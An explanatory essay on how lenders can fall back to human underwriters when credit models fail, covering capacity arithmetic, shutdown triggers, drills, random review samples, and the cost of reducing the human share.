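Many online lenders to small businesses stopped lending when the pandemic began. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) uses daily records from a platform that connects businesses with such lenders. In March 2020, applications more than doubled at their peak and the applicants' credit quality improved, but loan offers fell to less than a tenth of their peak by the end of the month. The lenders hardly adjusted their terms for businesses more exposed to the pandemic. They seem to have trusted their models until they realised that the models no longer worked, and then stopped lending. Banks, which often know their borrowers and use more than application data, kept lending.

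*Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021), an earlier version of the study, attributes the drop in lending mainly to a shortage of money rather than staff. Online lenders have no deposits, so they depend on credit lines and on investors who buy their loans, and both can disappear when existing borrowers are likely to default. Lenders with the riskiest customers tended to drop out first, which fits this explanation. More cautious lenders continued to make offers to applicants whom the others had turned down, so lending to these applicants was still possible. The lenders also answered applications at least as quickly as before, so the work had not overwhelmed them.

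Both explanations may be partly right. Experienced underwriters could have helped a lender that no longer trusted its model, but not one that had no money to lend. Pausing protected these lenders from making loans they couldn't assess, but small businesses lost a source of credit when many of them needed it most.

### Twenty-five people and 10,000 applications

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a day, and its 25 analysts decide 5% of them, or 20 each. If the model goes down, the lender needs 500 analysts to decide every application at that rate, 20 times as many as it has.

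| Staff available | Applications decided per day | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
| 25 analysts at 20 each | 500 | 5% |
| 25 analysts at 30 each | 750 | 7.5% |
| The same 25, plus 50 trained colleagues at 15 each | 1,500 | 15% |
| 500 analysts at 20 each | 10,000 | 100% |

The second row assumes that analysts can increase their output by half, as the mortgage officers did. At that rate, people could take over completely only if they already decided at least two-thirds of all applications. Few lenders are close to this, although Nissan's lending arm underwrote more than half of its loans manually and could have covered most of its work for a while. The 50 colleagues in the third row might be former analysts who now work in collections or dealer support. They triple the original team's normal capacity, but 85% of applications must still wait or go to an older scorecard.

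A scorecard rarely settles every case. Suppose it clearly approves or declines 6,500 of the day's applications and leaves 3,500 in doubt. The 75 staff can decide 1,500 of these, so the queue grows by 2,000 a day. After ten working days, 20,000 applicants are waiting, and many have probably borrowed elsewhere. Once the model returns, the staff have only 500 new cases a day to decide and can clear 1,000 a day from the queue, which takes another 20 working days. To keep the queue from growing, the lender could limit new applications or let the scorecard decide more of the doubtful cases, which would lead to more mistakes.

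The scorecard is a good substitute if the model's supplier has an outage or a software update introduces a fault, because borrowers still behave as they did in the data behind the scorecard. In a shock like the pandemic, the scorecard may be as wrong as the model, because it relies on the same inflated credit scores and its training data may be even older. Human judgment is most valuable in such a shock, but a team of 75 can apply it directly to only 15% of applications.

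People can affect many more cases by changing the rules than by reading files. In March 2020, a few experienced underwriters could have lowered the maximum loan-to-value ratio, required proof of income from people in closed industries, or set the system to treat recently improved credit scores with caution. Each change would have applied to all 10,000 applications the next morning. Such rules are cruder than reading each file, so they will turn away some good borrowers. A lender should also check whether they unfairly disadvantage a protected group.

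A lender can change its limits at once, but retraining a model requires repayment data that does not exist yet. Regulatory approval was not generally an obstacle to either change. Upstart had to notify the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) before making significant changes to its model, but this was a condition of a "no-action letter" it had obtained in 2020. The CFPB ended the arrangement in 2022 at Upstart's request, leaving the company free to change its model without the regulator's review and approval.

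### When to switch the model off, and who decides

A fallback plan needs triggers, which are conditions, agreed in advance, under which the firm will restrict or stop the model. Without them, managers have to decide during a crisis whether the problem is serious enough to act on, often while the sales team argues that it isn't.

Some triggers, such as a missing data feed or a sudden run of identical scores, can work within minutes. Others, such as a fall in the approval rate, take an hour or so. If the lender in the example decides 1,000 applications an hour and normally approves 70%, the hourly approval rate will typically vary by about 1.4 points by chance. A drop to 60% almost certainly has some other cause, although it may be a harmless one, such as an advertisement that attracted weaker applicants. The disagreement rate and early missed payments can take months to reveal a problem.

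None of these would have given much warning in March 2020. A lender therefore also needs triggers based on outside events, such as new unemployment claims doubling within two weeks or a government decision to let borrowers postpone payments. These triggers could bring in stricter limits that the underwriters have already prepared and send more of the riskiest applications to people, rather than having to shut the model down.

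Someone who can stop the model should be on duty whenever it is making decisions. If a fault makes the model wrongly approve 50 people an hour, a duty manager who acts within an hour limits the damage to 50 bad approvals, while a committee that meets after three ten-hour days will have 1,500 to deal with. The manager needs to be able to pause approvals without asking permission and without being punished for a false alarm. Keeping the model off for more than a day could require a senior executive's agreement, because a long pause is also expensive.

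Switching a model off means different things in different businesses. A car lender can hold applications for a few hours, but a card company has to accept or refuse each payment immediately, so it needs simple rules ready to run, such as blocking large payments from countries where the customer has never shopped. An insurer might keep paying claims automatically up to a fixed amount and have assessors examine larger ones. Each firm should choose a safe fallback beforehand and make sure that switching the model off produces it, because a payment system could otherwise approve everything once its fraud model is off.

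### Deciding whose case comes first

The lender's analysts can read only 1,500 applications a day, so it has to choose which ones they read. First-come, first-served is simple but wastes analysts' time on cases that a scorecard could settle. A better rule would be to start with the people whom delay would hurt most, such as a buyer who needs a car to get to work and whose old one has broken down. Analysts would then read applications where a person is likely to know or find out something the scorecard can't, such as one from a borrower whose employer has just reopened. A customer who wants to refinance a loan at a slightly lower rate can usually wait.

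Sorting by profit alone would give people with high incomes the quickest answers. The lender should therefore track waiting times for different groups and set a maximum wait. It also needs staff time to check the fallback itself. If analysts review 100 randomly chosen scorecard decisions a day and would reverse 20 instead of the usual 10, the lender should tighten the scorecard's limits or pause more cases.

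Someone must also review the decisions the model made before anyone noticed the fault. If the model misread incomes for six days, up to 60,000 applicants may have received a wrong answer. The lender can invite those it wrongly declined to apply again only if it kept a record of which version of the model decided each case.

### Rehearsal

A written plan may depend on things that fail along with the model. In a drill, the lender might discover that its analysts' screens get each applicant's monthly income from the same document-reading system that the model uses. Without that system, the analysts have to add up payslips by hand and can each decide only 14 cases a day instead of 20, so the capacity of the original 25 drops from 500 cases a day to 350. The drill might also show that the 50 colleagues lost their access to the lending system when they changed jobs.

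For a realistic drill, the lender could send a random 10% of its live applications through the fallback for one day each quarter, without warning the analysts. It would measure how many cases they decided, how long customers waited and how many decisions a blind review would reverse. Staff who usually see the model's recommendation may be slower or less accurate without it, and the drill would reveal this while affecting only 1,000 applications out of 10,000. Some drills should include an outage at an outside supplier. Singapore's draft guidelines, as Bird & Bird summarise them, asked financial firms to have contingency plans for AI supplied by other companies.

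No drill can fully imitate a pandemic, when a fifth of the staff may be ill and the rest working from home. The lender can still redo its calculations for a smaller staff. If 15 of the 75 are absent, capacity falls from 1,500 applications to about 1,200, and the scorecard must decide 88% of applications to prevent a queue.

### Bringing the model back

The lender should decide in advance what evidence it needs before restarting the model, because the pressure to restart will grow as the queue does. After a software fault, it can run the repaired model in shadow on the applications that people decided during the outage. If the model now reads incomes correctly and its decisions differ from the analysts' about as often as before the fault, the lender can send it perhaps a tenth of new applications on the first day, half by the end of the week and the rest after that. Someone outside the sales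 team should approve each step.

Clearing the queue all at once would be risky. The model could decide 20,000 waiting applications in minutes, but any remaining fault would affect all of them before anyone had checked any. Some applicants' circumstances will also have changed while they waited.

Recovering from a shock to borrowers takes longer, because the old model may be working as its developers intended and still be wrong about the new conditions. The lender could bring the model back under the stricter limits and relax them as payment records build up. It should also label every loan made during the fallback. These borrowers were selected in an unusual way, and a model trained on them without that label could mispredict who repays.

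### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A lender could find out whether people judge better than models after a shock if it was already assigning loans at random to one or the other when the shock arrived. Suppose 3% of the loans decided by people default and 5.6% of those decided by the model, a gap equal to the largest one Khoei found between mixed and fully automated lenders. If people decided 10% of the loans, the lender would need only about 410 human-decided loans to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A lender that makes 3,000 loans a month would have them in about six weeks, or four months if clustering by dealer and month tripled the requirement, and would then have to wait for the defaults.

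The split should have a third group, in which the model decides under stricter limits written by experienced underwriters. If these loans did as well as the ones analysts decided individually, a lender could prepare for shocks with a few experts and a good set of emergency rules. If the analysts' loans did clearly better, the lender would have a much stronger reason to keep a large team. The lender would have to compare both how many loans each group made and how many defaulted.

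Whether enough people can take over is easier to test because the test doesn't require a recession. Supervisors could ask lenders to report the results of unannounced drills and real outages in a common form: how many cases people decided each day, how long applicants waited, how many gave up, and how often a later review reversed the decision. Records from 20 or 30 lenders would show how much of the full caseload people can handle when they normally decide 5% of cases, and whether lenders that rely on a second model recover faster.

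## What the human share costs and when to reduce it

An analyst who decides 20 applications a day can decide about 400 a month. A lender with 20,000 monthly applications needs one full-time analyst for a 2% human share, and 50 to decide everything. Wages are the easiest cost to count, but if the lender acts on the analysts' decisions, delays and poorer decisions can cost more.

### The price of one review

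FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, published labour costs for money-laundering checks in a notice titled *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020). Using 2019 data, it estimated that bank staff spend 20 minutes, at an average labour cost of $49 an hour, deciding whether a suspicious case merits a report to the government. If it doesn't, they spend another 25 minutes, at $29 an hour, documenting why. Closing a case without a report therefore costs about $28.

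FinCEN's estimate of the time needed to file a suspicious activity report left out the earlier work of running the monitoring system, dismissing false alarms and gathering information on the remaining cases. The Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group, surveyed banks and estimated 21.41 hours per report, compared with FinCEN's 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN underestimates time required to file suspicious activity report*. Banks have a reason to overstate the burden, but the missing stages probably explain much of the gap.

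Most of the available figures for loans come from companies that sell automation. Instabase's marketing brochure *Accelerate Mortgage Decisioning and Revenue Growth While Containing Cost* puts the savings at 9 to 36 minutes of an underwriter's time per mortgage application. Cotality, which sells software for verifying borrowers' details, advertises savings of 7.7 hours and about $323 per loan, based on a survey of 115 lenders, but this covers collecting and checking documents, not deciding on the loan. A human share is therefore fairly cheap if analysts read files the lender has already assembled, and much more expensive if they have to gather their own evidence.

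The examples below use an illustrative cost of $20 per review, which covers 24 minutes at FinCEN's $49 an hour. That is trivial compared with the cost of making a mortgage. Freddie Mac's *2024 Cost to Originate Study* (2024) found that the average cost rose by 35%, or about $3,000, in three years, which implies a total of around $11,600. But $20 is more than the average first loan in the Nigerian smartphone trial, so a lender of that kind could afford to review only a tiny fraction of its applications.

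### Delay, worse decisions and unequal treatment

Some customers leave when a quick decision is delayed. Klein and Li (2023) surveyed 24 life insurers for *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report*, which the Society of Actuaries sponsored. In the society's previous survey, published in 2019, an average of 4% of applicants eligible for the quick process withdrew when the insurer waived their medical tests, and 8% when it didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the delay and the tests may not explain the whole gap.

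Suppose a lender loses an extra 4% of applicants when people decide their cases. Of 400 applicants a month, 16 would leave, including about 11 whom the lender would have approved. At an average profit of $1,500 a loan, the lender would lose about $17,000, twice what it pays the analyst.

Poorer decisions can cost more than the review itself. In the car-lending experiment by Jansen and colleagues, the lender earned $2.70 less on every $100 lent when people rather than a model underwrote the loan. On a $20,000 loan, that is $540, or 27 times the cost of the review. A lender whose analysts have useful information that its model lacks might instead earn more when people underwrite.

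A human share also means that two people with identical files may get different answers, or the same answer a week apart, because one was randomly assigned to an analyst. Random assignment can give everyone the same odds of human review, but firms don't always set it up that way. One insurer told Klein and Li that in 2019 it had sent 25% of eligible women and 75% of eligible men through full underwriting.

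A lender can avoid most of these costs by auditing the model's decisions after they take effect. But it then gets no loans chosen by people, so it can't compare their performance with that of loans chosen by the model. That comparison justifies the costs mainly at launch, or when the lender seriously doubts that its model is better than its staff.

### Why the number of cases matters more than the percentage

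The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size, not on how many cases the lender decides in total. The monthly disagreement check described earlier needs 400 cases for a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, whether the lender is large or small.

| | 20,000 applications a month | 1,000 applications a month |
|---|---|---|
| Human share needed for 400 cases | 2% | 40% |
| Review cost per application received | $0.40 | $8 |
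| Human share for 400 cases in each of ten customer segments | 20% | Impossible |

If the small lender used the large one's 2% human share, it would review 20 cases a month. The standard error would be eight percentage points, so the disagreement rate could double unnoticed. The lender could instead review 100 cases a month and assess the combined results every four months, but warnings would come later. If the large lender also accepts later warnings and reviews 400 cases from each of its ten segments per quarter instead of per month, its human share falls from 20% to about 7%.

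Fannie Mae is a company that buys mortgages from American lenders. Its *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires them to review the full files of either a random 10% of their new loans or a statistical sample precise to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, calculated over six months. If 5% of loans have defects, the statistical sample needs about 460 loans. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month would review 600 in six months under the 10% rule, so the choice makes little difference to it. A lender that makes 20,000 a month would review 12,000, about 26 times as many as it needs for that precision.

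Munich Re likewise sees no single correct percentage for life insurers and suggests several hundred to 1,000 full reviews a year. That is far fewer than 400 a month because the insurers mainly want a reliable estimate of how many extra deaths to expect and have less need to detect a problem within weeks.

The percentage does matter for deterrence. An applicant who is thinking of hiding a smoking habit cares about her own chance of being tested, not how many other people the insurer tests. A large firm that cuts its share from 10% to 1% may still have plenty of cases for measuring errors, but applicants and sales agents have less reason to be truthful.

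### Rare errors and the rule of three

Some errors are so serious that the lender wants to know they almost never happen, such as approving a loan in the name of someone who never applied. Reviewers may check hundreds of cases and find none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random cases is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

This chance falls to 5% when *np* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. So if reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, the lender can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Finding no errors in 300 cases gives a limit of about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error, or seven and a half months at 400 cases a month. A lender with 20,000 monthly applications could still make up to 20 such errors a month.

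Finding one serious error in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the true error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The rule holds only if reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only 55%, as in the earlier example of planted mistakes in files that showed the model's recommendation, finding no errors in 300 cases gives an upper limit of about 1.8%.

The count starts again when the model changes substantially. If a supplier releases a new version every three months, a bank that reviews 400 cases a month can review only 1,200 per version, so it can't get the limit below 0.25%. The bank can review more cases each month, or use controls that don't depend on the model, such as confirming every applicant's identity by a separate route.

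### Setting the cost of review against the cost of a fault

Reviewing more cases finds faults sooner, but each additional hundred saves less time than the previous hundred. Suppose a software update makes a model misread some incomes. Each month the model approves 700 applicants it should have declined and declines 700 it should have approved, so the approval rate stays at 70% and attracts no attention. The disagreement rate between analysts and the model rises from 15% to 20%. Twenty more borrowers default each month, and each costs the lender $11,500, which is the $10,000 loss plus the $1,500 it would have earned from a borrower who repaid. The fault therefore costs $230,000 a month.

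If a fault like this happens once every five years, each month of delay in finding it adds about $3,800 to the lender's average monthly costs. The table uses the simple monthly alarm described earlier and the illustrative $20 per review.

| Cases reviewed a month | Cost of review | Average months to find the fault | Expected monthly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | 11.4 | $44,000 | $46,000 |
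| 200 | $4,000 | 6 | $23,000 | $27,000 |
| 400 | $8,000 | 2.4 | $9,000 | $17,000 |
| 800 | $16,000 | 1.3 | $5,000 | $21,000 |
| 1,600 | $32,000 | 1 | $4,000 | $36,000 |

Of these options, reviewing 400 cases is the cheapest. The cheapest would be 800 if such faults happened every two years, as they might with a new model, and 200 if they happened every 20 years. This is the financial argument for starting with more reviews and cutting back as the model proves reliable.

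A lender with 1,000 applications a month would lose a twentieth as much from the fault but pay the same for each review. Reviewing 400 cases instead of 100 would cost it $6,000 more a month and save about $1,700. On money alone, small lenders should review few cases, but their customers deserve as much protection as anyone else's. The calculation includes only the lender's losses, not the harm to 700 people a month who should have got a loan and didn't.

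The table also assumes that nothing else would reveal the fault. Here, early missed payments would reveal it only slowly, because 20 extra defaults are hard to see among 14,000 new loans. If a fault doubled defaults, missed payments would reveal it within about four months, and the analysts' decisions would add less. The figures are also useless if the analysts read incomes from the same faulty field as the model.

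### Random cases or doubtful cases

Many firms would rather have their reviewers work on cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. An analyst seems more likely to be useful in reviewing an applicant whose predicted chance of default is close to the lender's cutoff than one whose predicted chance is 2%.

For example, a model might make 1,000 mistakes on 20,000 applications, including 300 on the 1,000 applications it is least sure about. If analysts take over those 1,000 applications, total mistakes fall by 50 if the analysts get 25% wrong, but rise by 50 if they get 35% wrong. Referral helps only if analysts do better than the model on the referred cases, which may be hard for everyone.

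*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) illustrates this with an environmental prediction system and simulated reviewers. The model alone was right 92.7% of the time. Reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy to 93.6%, while reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. Reviewers broke even at 93.05%, the model's own accuracy on the cases referred to them. Whether review was worth its price depended on the cost of a missed problem. When a miss cost little, the system with review cost about 3% more than full automation, but when a miss cost 20 times as much, it cost 78% less.

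Referring fewer cases to human experts can save a firm money, but it usually lets more mistakes through. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) reports this trade-off in tests of two methods for identifying untrustworthy predictions to send to experts.

In the example, the other 700 mistakes are among the 19,000 applications that the model was confident about, which no analyst sees. A forged payslip showing a high income makes a model more confident. A random sample of 400 from those 19,000 would contain about 15 mistakes. Correcting those 15 would not fix the problem, but finding them would alert the lender to it.

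Referring only doubtful cases can also burden some groups more than others, because models tend to be less certain about people who were rare in their training data. Suppose recent immigrants make up 10% of applicants but 30% of the 1,000 doubtful cases. Then 15% of recent immigrants wait for an analyst, compared with about 4% of everyone else. This is a long-standing concern. The Minneapolis Fed's *AU borrowing costs and the profitability of mortgage origination* warned that borrowers in the "gray" area who still needed a full human review might miss out on the savings from automation, or even pay more.

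*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines a related arrangement under British law. People decide every loan with a model's help, but the system hides the model's prediction when it is too uncertain. Applicants from under-represented groups are then more likely to face longer waits and to depend on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 unless the lender shows that the rule is a proportionate way to reduce mistakes. The lender would have to consider alternatives, such as correcting the model's confidence for the affected group or showing the prediction with a warning. The argument seems to apply at least as strongly to a lender that automates the cases where the model is confident, because the difference in waiting times would be greater.

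### A random core with referrals

A lender can use both methods if it keeps their results apart. It might have analysts check 400 random applications a month and also decide the 1,000 most doubtful ones, for a total human share of about 7%. The random sample is used to measure how well the model is doing, and the referrals are meant to improve individual decisions.

Fannie Mae uses the same division. Its lenders must also pick loans that look risky, such as those whose borrowers default early, and these picks "supplement, but do not replace" the random sample. Seeman and Herzog make a similar distinction in life insurance, where targeted audits give more protection but are less useful for monitoring because they over-represent cases the process probably got wrong.

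If analysts disagree with the model on 15% of the random cases and 40% of the referrals, the pooled rate is 33%. That figure describes neither group, and it changes whenever the lender adjusts its referral rule. The lender should draw the random core before picking out the doubtful cases, so that the core represents all applications.

Analysts should decide the random cases without seeing the model's prediction. For referrals, the lender mostly wants the best decision, so it could follow Sargeant and colleagues and show analysts the prediction with a warning, if its analysts decide better that way in tests.

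One objection to the random core is that analysts will spend most of their time on it approving people whom anyone would approve. Weighting the sample towards cases where a mistake would be expensive reduces this waste. For example, one insurer in Klein and Li's survey fully underwrites every tenth eligible applicant below $1 million of cover and every fifth above it. But the sample should still include cases that look easy, because they could include errors made with high confidence.

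However, the core does little to prepare people for fallback. It is only enough work for one analyst, so if the lender divides it among 25 people, each gets 16 cases a month, which is less than a day's practice. A lender that wants people to take over during a failure has to budget separately for drills, rotation or a larger human share.

### How firms have reduced their share

The best-documented example of a shrinking human share is in life insurance. Seeman and Herzog recommend starting with broad checks and then reducing them, and report that some insurers check every case during a pilot. Klein and Li found that insurers randomly selected an average of 8% of eligible applications for full underwriting in 2019, and 4% in 2022.

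One company accounts for most of that drop. It held out about half of its eligible applicants in 2019 and 2020, and no more than a tenth in 2021. Without it, the average would have fallen only from about 5.5% to 4%. Another insurer halved its rate from 10% to 5% in June 2019. A third insurer stopped its holdouts because of COVID and restarted them in spring 2022 with a target of 5%. Six of the 21 insurers that gave a figure for 2022 expected to hold out no applicants.

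It is less clear that insurers' results justified the reduction. The average share of holdouts in which full underwriting confirmed the quick decision fell from 79% in 2019 to an expected 71% in 2022. Klein and Li's rough estimate of the extra deaths implied by the mistakes rose from 14% to 17%. These are simple averages across 13 to 15 companies, not always the same ones, so the decline may not be real. But Seeman and Herzog found that, among programmes they could follow for several years, more got worse than got better. They suggest applicants may have become more likely to hide things as they learned about the route without medical tests. If so, cutting the checks could make the model's decisions worse.

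Upstart, the lending marketplace, automated faster. It reported that people were involved in about 30% of its loans in 2020. By the third quarter of 2025 that had fallen to 9%, based on the automated share reported by PYMNTS. Upstart counts a loan as fully automated only if nobody is involved between the first rate request and the final funding. Its staff mostly verified information and looked for fraud, so the decline reflects the automation of those checks more than of credit judgment.

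Many banks plan to automate more decisions before their controls are ready. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, in which 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. Only 19% had real-time monitoring for drift, and 42% had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses its limits. SAS and Microsoft sell AI products to banks, so they gain if banks worry about such gaps.

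### A schedule for going down, and back up

A lender should tie each reduction to evidence and not to a date. Here is an illustrative schedule for one with 20,000 applications a month that is replacing human underwriters with a model:

| Stage | Cases people decide each month | Monthly cost | Conditions for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 20,000 (100%) | $400,000 | No serious model error in 3,000 random cases; a tested off switch |
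| Random split | 10,000 (50%) | $200,000 | At least three months of loans; missed payments no worse than on people's loans; no unexplained gap for any customer group |
| Reduced share | 2,000 (10%) | $40,000 | A year of repayment records in line with predictions; six months without an unexplained alarm |
| Random core and referrals | 400 random and 1,000 referred (7%) | $28,000 | None: this is the floor |

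The human share falls sharply, from 50% to 10%, because a random split is expensive and is no longer needed once the lender has enough loans to compare. The last step saves only $12,000 a month, so it isn't urgent. A lender that finds its analysts do no better than the model on referrals can stop the referrals and keep the core, which costs $8,000 a month.

A lender should raise the human share more quickly than it lowers it. It could return to 10% as soon as it retrains the model, finds a serious error in the random core, or fails to explain an alarm within two weeks. When it starts serving a new kind of customer, people could decide all of those customers' applications at first, while the human share for everyone else stays the same. The lender should also raise the share when one of its triggers for outside shocks is met.

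All this depends on having the staff. If each analyst handles 400 cases a month, the floor takes three or four analysts, the 10% stage takes five, and the 50% random split takes 25. A lender that has kept only four can return to 10% by borrowing one more person, but it can't return to 50%. A lender would be wise to run at the lower share for about six months, with the spare analysts on other work, before letting any of them go.
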